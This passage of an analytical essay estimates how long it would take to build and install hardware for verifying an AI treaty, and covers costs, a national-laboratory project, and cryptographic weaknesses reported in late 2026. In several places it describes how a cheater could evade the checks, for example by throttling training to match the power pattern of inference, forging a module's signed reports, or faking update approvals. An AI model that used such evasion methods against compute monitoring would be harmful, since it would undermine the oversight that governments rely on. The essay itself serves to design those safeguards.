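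But some secrets lose their value quickly. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who had seen sensitive code could live on site for a while and have limited contact with home. If AI were advancing fast, what they knew might be obsolete within months or a couple of years.

Checking training as well as inference probably adds at least another year. No published schedule covers training checks, and Plan A leaves them for the years after the treaty is signed.

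Site access can save time, because inspectors in the building can often do work that would otherwise require technology that doesn't exist yet. For example, if chips used 40% of their capacity in training and 20% in inference, a power meter could tell the two apart, unless a cheater slowed its training to 20% and took twice as long. Scher and Thiergart propose letting inspectors read the code temporarily while the meters record how the chips behave on known work, so that a cheater would have to imitate a much more specific pattern. They think this is feasible in under two years, although mass-producing the meters could take months to years.

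Overlapping the steps saves months rather than years, and it may save nothing if the red team finds a flaw in the hardware.

Covert compute comes last because governments can search for hidden chips while engineers build the equipment, so it hardly affects the installation date. But hidden chips could determine whether the finished system is worth relying on.

### A worked schedule

Suppose, for illustration, that research takes 12 months, and that testing, manufacture and installation take six months each. Done in sequence, these steps would take 30 months, so a program that started in January 2027 would finish in July 2029.

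That assumes the device passes its first test. Let *p* be the chance that a round of testing fails, and let *c* be the number of months needed to redesign the device and test it again. The first failure happens with probability *p* and adds *c* months. A second failure in a row happens with probability *p*², a third with *p*³, and so on. The expected extra delay is therefore:

*c* × (*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …) = *c* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

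| Chance that a round fails | Expected delay if a fix takes 6 months | Expected delay if a chip redesign takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 24 months | 48 months |

If the chance of failure is 50%, the program takes an average of 36 months for equipment that engineers can fix in six months, and 42 months for a chip. Manufacturing the chip and installing it widely would also take more than six months, so 42 months is optimistic.

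A government that stakes its security on the date needs more than an average estimate. To be at least 90% sure of finishing on time, it would have to allow for three failures in a row. The equipment would then take 48 months and the chip 66, which moves the dates to January 2031 and July 2032. Experts may disagree partly because some give the date if all goes well, while others allow for failures.

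Real test rounds are not independent. Designers learn from each failure, so the next round should be more likely to succeed. But if the whole approach is unsound, every round will fail until somebody replaces it. The schedule also ends at installation, and the two governments may need many more months to accept the system.

### What money could speed up

Equipment prices are unlikely to be the main obstacle. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping the traffic inside a data center would cost about 0.2–1.5% of the site's total price. For a $10 billion data center, that is $20 million to $150 million.

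Money helps most when it pays for several designs at once. If two teams build different devices and each has a 50% chance of failing a round of testing, the chance that both fail is 25%. If each failed round takes six months to fix, the second design cuts the expected delay from six months to two. If it takes a 12-month chip redesign, the expected delay falls from 12 months to four. The gain is smaller if both designs share a weakness. The second design also needs its own red team, and the United States has only a handful of excellent hardware red teams.

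A large budget could also pay for more engineers, test racks, a reserved production line and installation crews. Suppose it cut research to eight months, and manufacture and installation to four months each, while testing still took six. The program would then take 22 months, or 24 with the expected delay for two designs. It would finish in January 2029, a year earlier than the single-design program with its average delay.

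The engineers would have a starting point. Participants in the Berkeley workshop described in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* mostly agreed on the simplest verification system worth building. It would combine devices retrofitted outside the chips with a group of checking computers that can send out very little data. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo wants AI companies to set up divisions for this kind of work, including work on kits that would restrict existing data centers to inference.

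Some steps would hardly get faster with more money. A factory still needs months to make a test batch of chips, and a new hardware security expert needs years of training. Money can fund research on a trustworthy shared data center, but it can't guarantee that a solution exists or make Beijing trust a device that Chinese experts have never examined. Early spending is therefore more valuable than late spending, because hiring more engineers in an emergency wouldn't recover the lost time.

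### A project in a US national laboratory

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes giving the verification work to a US Department of Energy national laboratory. The paper considers what should happen if the US government takes direct control of the race to build AGI (AI that matches or exceeds humans at every mental task). A verification project would keep open the option of stopping the race and making a deal with China.

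Sandia National Laboratories is the suggested place for this work because it already researches remote sensing and verification. Its staff could study how to detect forbidden training from energy use and how to find undeclared data centers. The second task would fill a gap in most published designs.

The project would be separate from the secret AGI program. Its staff would need less strict security clearances, and it could work with foreign researchers. Nvidia would help develop the hardware under a defense contract, which the government could force the company to prioritize.

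Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that about 18 months of concerted work could produce compelling prototypes of FlexHEG security modules. The illustrative schedule allows 18 months for research and then another 18 for testing, manufacture and installation, for a total of 36 months. For a retrofit that engineers can fix in six months, the average redesign delay raises the total to 42 months. A project that began in January 2027 would then finish in mid-2030.

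Sandia, a national laboratory, would be a good place to test equipment by attacking it, and it could start with network taps while Nvidia worked on the slower problem of chips. But Sandia also designs parts of American nuclear weapons, so a Chinese security agency would be very unlikely to trust a monitoring device from Sandia and Nvidia. The proposal makes more sense if China runs a similar project and the two countries exchange designs from the start, so that each can build its own devices.

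### Can AI do the engineering?

Chip companies already use AI agents in design. According to *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026), Nvidia is working with Cadence and Synopsys, which make much of the industry's design software. Engineers can use AI to explore more designs and check them more often against the laws of physics and the factory's rules.

There is still little evidence for a faster schedule. Nvidia says that in its own early tests, two of the main programs for simulating and checking chips ran 1.5 times as fast on its new processor as on a competing AMD one. Those tests don't show how much time Nvidia saves compared with its previous methods. Burt reports that bringing a chip to market can still take years. Nvidia is using the new processor to help design its successor, which is due in 2028.

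AI could help more with formal proofs, which show mathematically that a design always does what its specification requires. Writing these proofs by hand is slow, but AI systems can now produce long, difficult ones, and Anthropic's November papers on lattice cryptography came with computer-checked proofs. A tap that computes fingerprints in fixed circuits is a good candidate for a formal proof because it has few functions. Each government could run its own proof checker, so neither would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

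The proof would cover only the chip's design. A factory could still sabotage the chip while making it, and the device could still leak data through the timing of its signals if the specification didn't cover timing. Engineers would spend less time finding logical errors, but inspectors would still have to take samples apart.

METR, an independent evaluation organization, provides broader evidence about AI labor in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the study found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

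The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding is about software research with clear answers, so it doesn't show that hardware teams would speed up as much.

If the research step did speed up by the same factor, it would take between four and 11 months instead of 12, shortening the 30-month program by one to eight months. Even if AI finished the research instantly, testing, manufacture and installation would still take 18 months. Robots won't replace installation crews soon. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, but fitting sealed equipment around a running server is much harder.

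AI labor could even leave verification further behind AI capabilities. If the pace of research doubles, the verification program takes 24 months instead of 30. But if AI capabilities also advance twice as fast, they progress as much in those 24 months as they would have in 48 months at the earlier pace, compared with 30 months' worth of progress during the slower program.

### AI also helps the attackers

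In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they affect even a perfectly built device. The companies told the US government but published neither the methods nor the names of the algorithms. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, don't have these weaknesses.

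A verifier can trust a security module's signed reports only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. Otherwise, a cheater could take the public key from the inspectors' records, work out the private key and sign false reports on another computer. The cheater would not need to open the module's enclosure, so inspectors would find every seal intact.

The manufacturer's keys are an even better target. A cheater who had them could certify modules that don't exist and report that data centers are full of chips that are actually somewhere else.

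On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA 2026) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A root of trust is the part of a device, often a fixed key or piece of code, on which the rest of its security depends. Some owners may therefore have to replace their hardware.

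Outsiders disagree about which algorithms are weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are among the most common bases for digital signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. The NSA told operators to look for these curves but did not list RSA, an older method, or P-384, a larger curve.

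*Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is less confident, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that a source told the security expert Bruce Schneier that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken. The claim is second-hand, but a treaty that will last for decades shouldn't depend on it being false.

The fix is fairly easy for a module that is still being designed. Its designers can use ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard, from the start. They need to leave room for its signatures, which take up 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a signature on a 256-bit elliptic curve. They could also have the module sign every report with a second method based on different mathematics, so that a cheater would have to break both.

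Installed modules are much harder to fix. If the signatures that approve FlexHEG updates become forgeable, one government could fake the other's approval and loosen the rules. An emergency update sent over the network could be forged in the same way, so inspectors might have to visit every server. Even then, as Valsorda points out, authentication isn't secure until a system no longer accepts any vulnerable keys.

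Other designs depend less on signatures. The list of suspect algorithms that Valsorda quotes contains no hash functions, so it gives no reason to doubt the fingerprints in Cankaya's taps. Guards and simple optical parts protect the cables that carry the fingerprints. The shared data center is more exposed because companies would send it encrypted evidence. A spy could copy the files and decrypt them years later, so the facility would need post-quantum encryption from its first day. Many zero-knowledge proof systems use pairing-based cryptography, which is on the NSA's list. If that cryptography is weak, a cheater might be able to prove a false statement.

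The findings are secret, so the US government now knows about weaknesses that the Chinese government may not have found. This also complicates a treaty, because China would have reason to suspect that Washington could forge an American-approved signature. That favors designs in which each side builds its own devices and watches the cables.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Companies can evidently hurry when most of the work is in software. Hurst notes that the NSA's audience may have to keep equipment running for decades, and verification hardware inside data centers could face the same problem.

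Better attackers would also lengthen the illustrative schedule. Suppose AI halves the time for a fix from six months to three, but AI-assisted red teams raise the chance of failing a round from 50% to 80%. The expected delay doubles, from six months to 12. It is still better to fail before installation, because a hostile government will use AI to attack the finished system too. Program managers should therefore give red teams the strongest models available and expect early rounds to go badly.

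### Whether the tools would arrive in time

On November 27, 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed their forecasts with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who summarizes them in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20%. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

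In the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the United States and China did nothing to stop it.

| Illustrative program starting in January 2027 | First large sites equipped |
|---|---|
| Crash program at a few sites, as Harack and colleagues estimate | January 2028 |
| Well-funded retrofit with two designs | January 2029 |
| Retrofit with one design and an average delay | January 2030 |

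If Kokotajlo is right, even the well-funded retrofit would probably be too late. Governments would have to rely on what they could install by the end of 2028, such as audited logs, whistleblower programs, inspectors who disconnect the training networks, and perhaps checks at a few key sites. If Erdil is right, the retrofit would have about an 80% chance of coming before any such explosion. But a 20% chance of being too late is high for something this dangerous. The program would also cost little compared with the data centers it protects.

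The disagreement is mostly about whether AI can keep improving itself through better software, without more chips. Erdil thinks the evidence that it can is weak. This matters for verification because nearly every design assumes that dangerous training needs many chips. Erdil described the fast case as roughly ten years of progress in six months. If algorithms became three times as efficient with each of those ten years of progress, the same result would take about 1/59,000 as much computing, and a training run that once took 100,000 chips would fit on two. Progress might well stall long before that, but inspectors who count chips and tap cables couldn't catch up once it had begun. Governments would need the checks working beforehand to prevent it.

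Kokotajlo and Erdil give different probabilities, but according to Patel, both think that society needs a plan that makes sense in either case, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may need a treaty. Harack and colleagues add a practical reason to begin before the forecasters settle their disagreement: research done now can reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns that would make governments refuse it.
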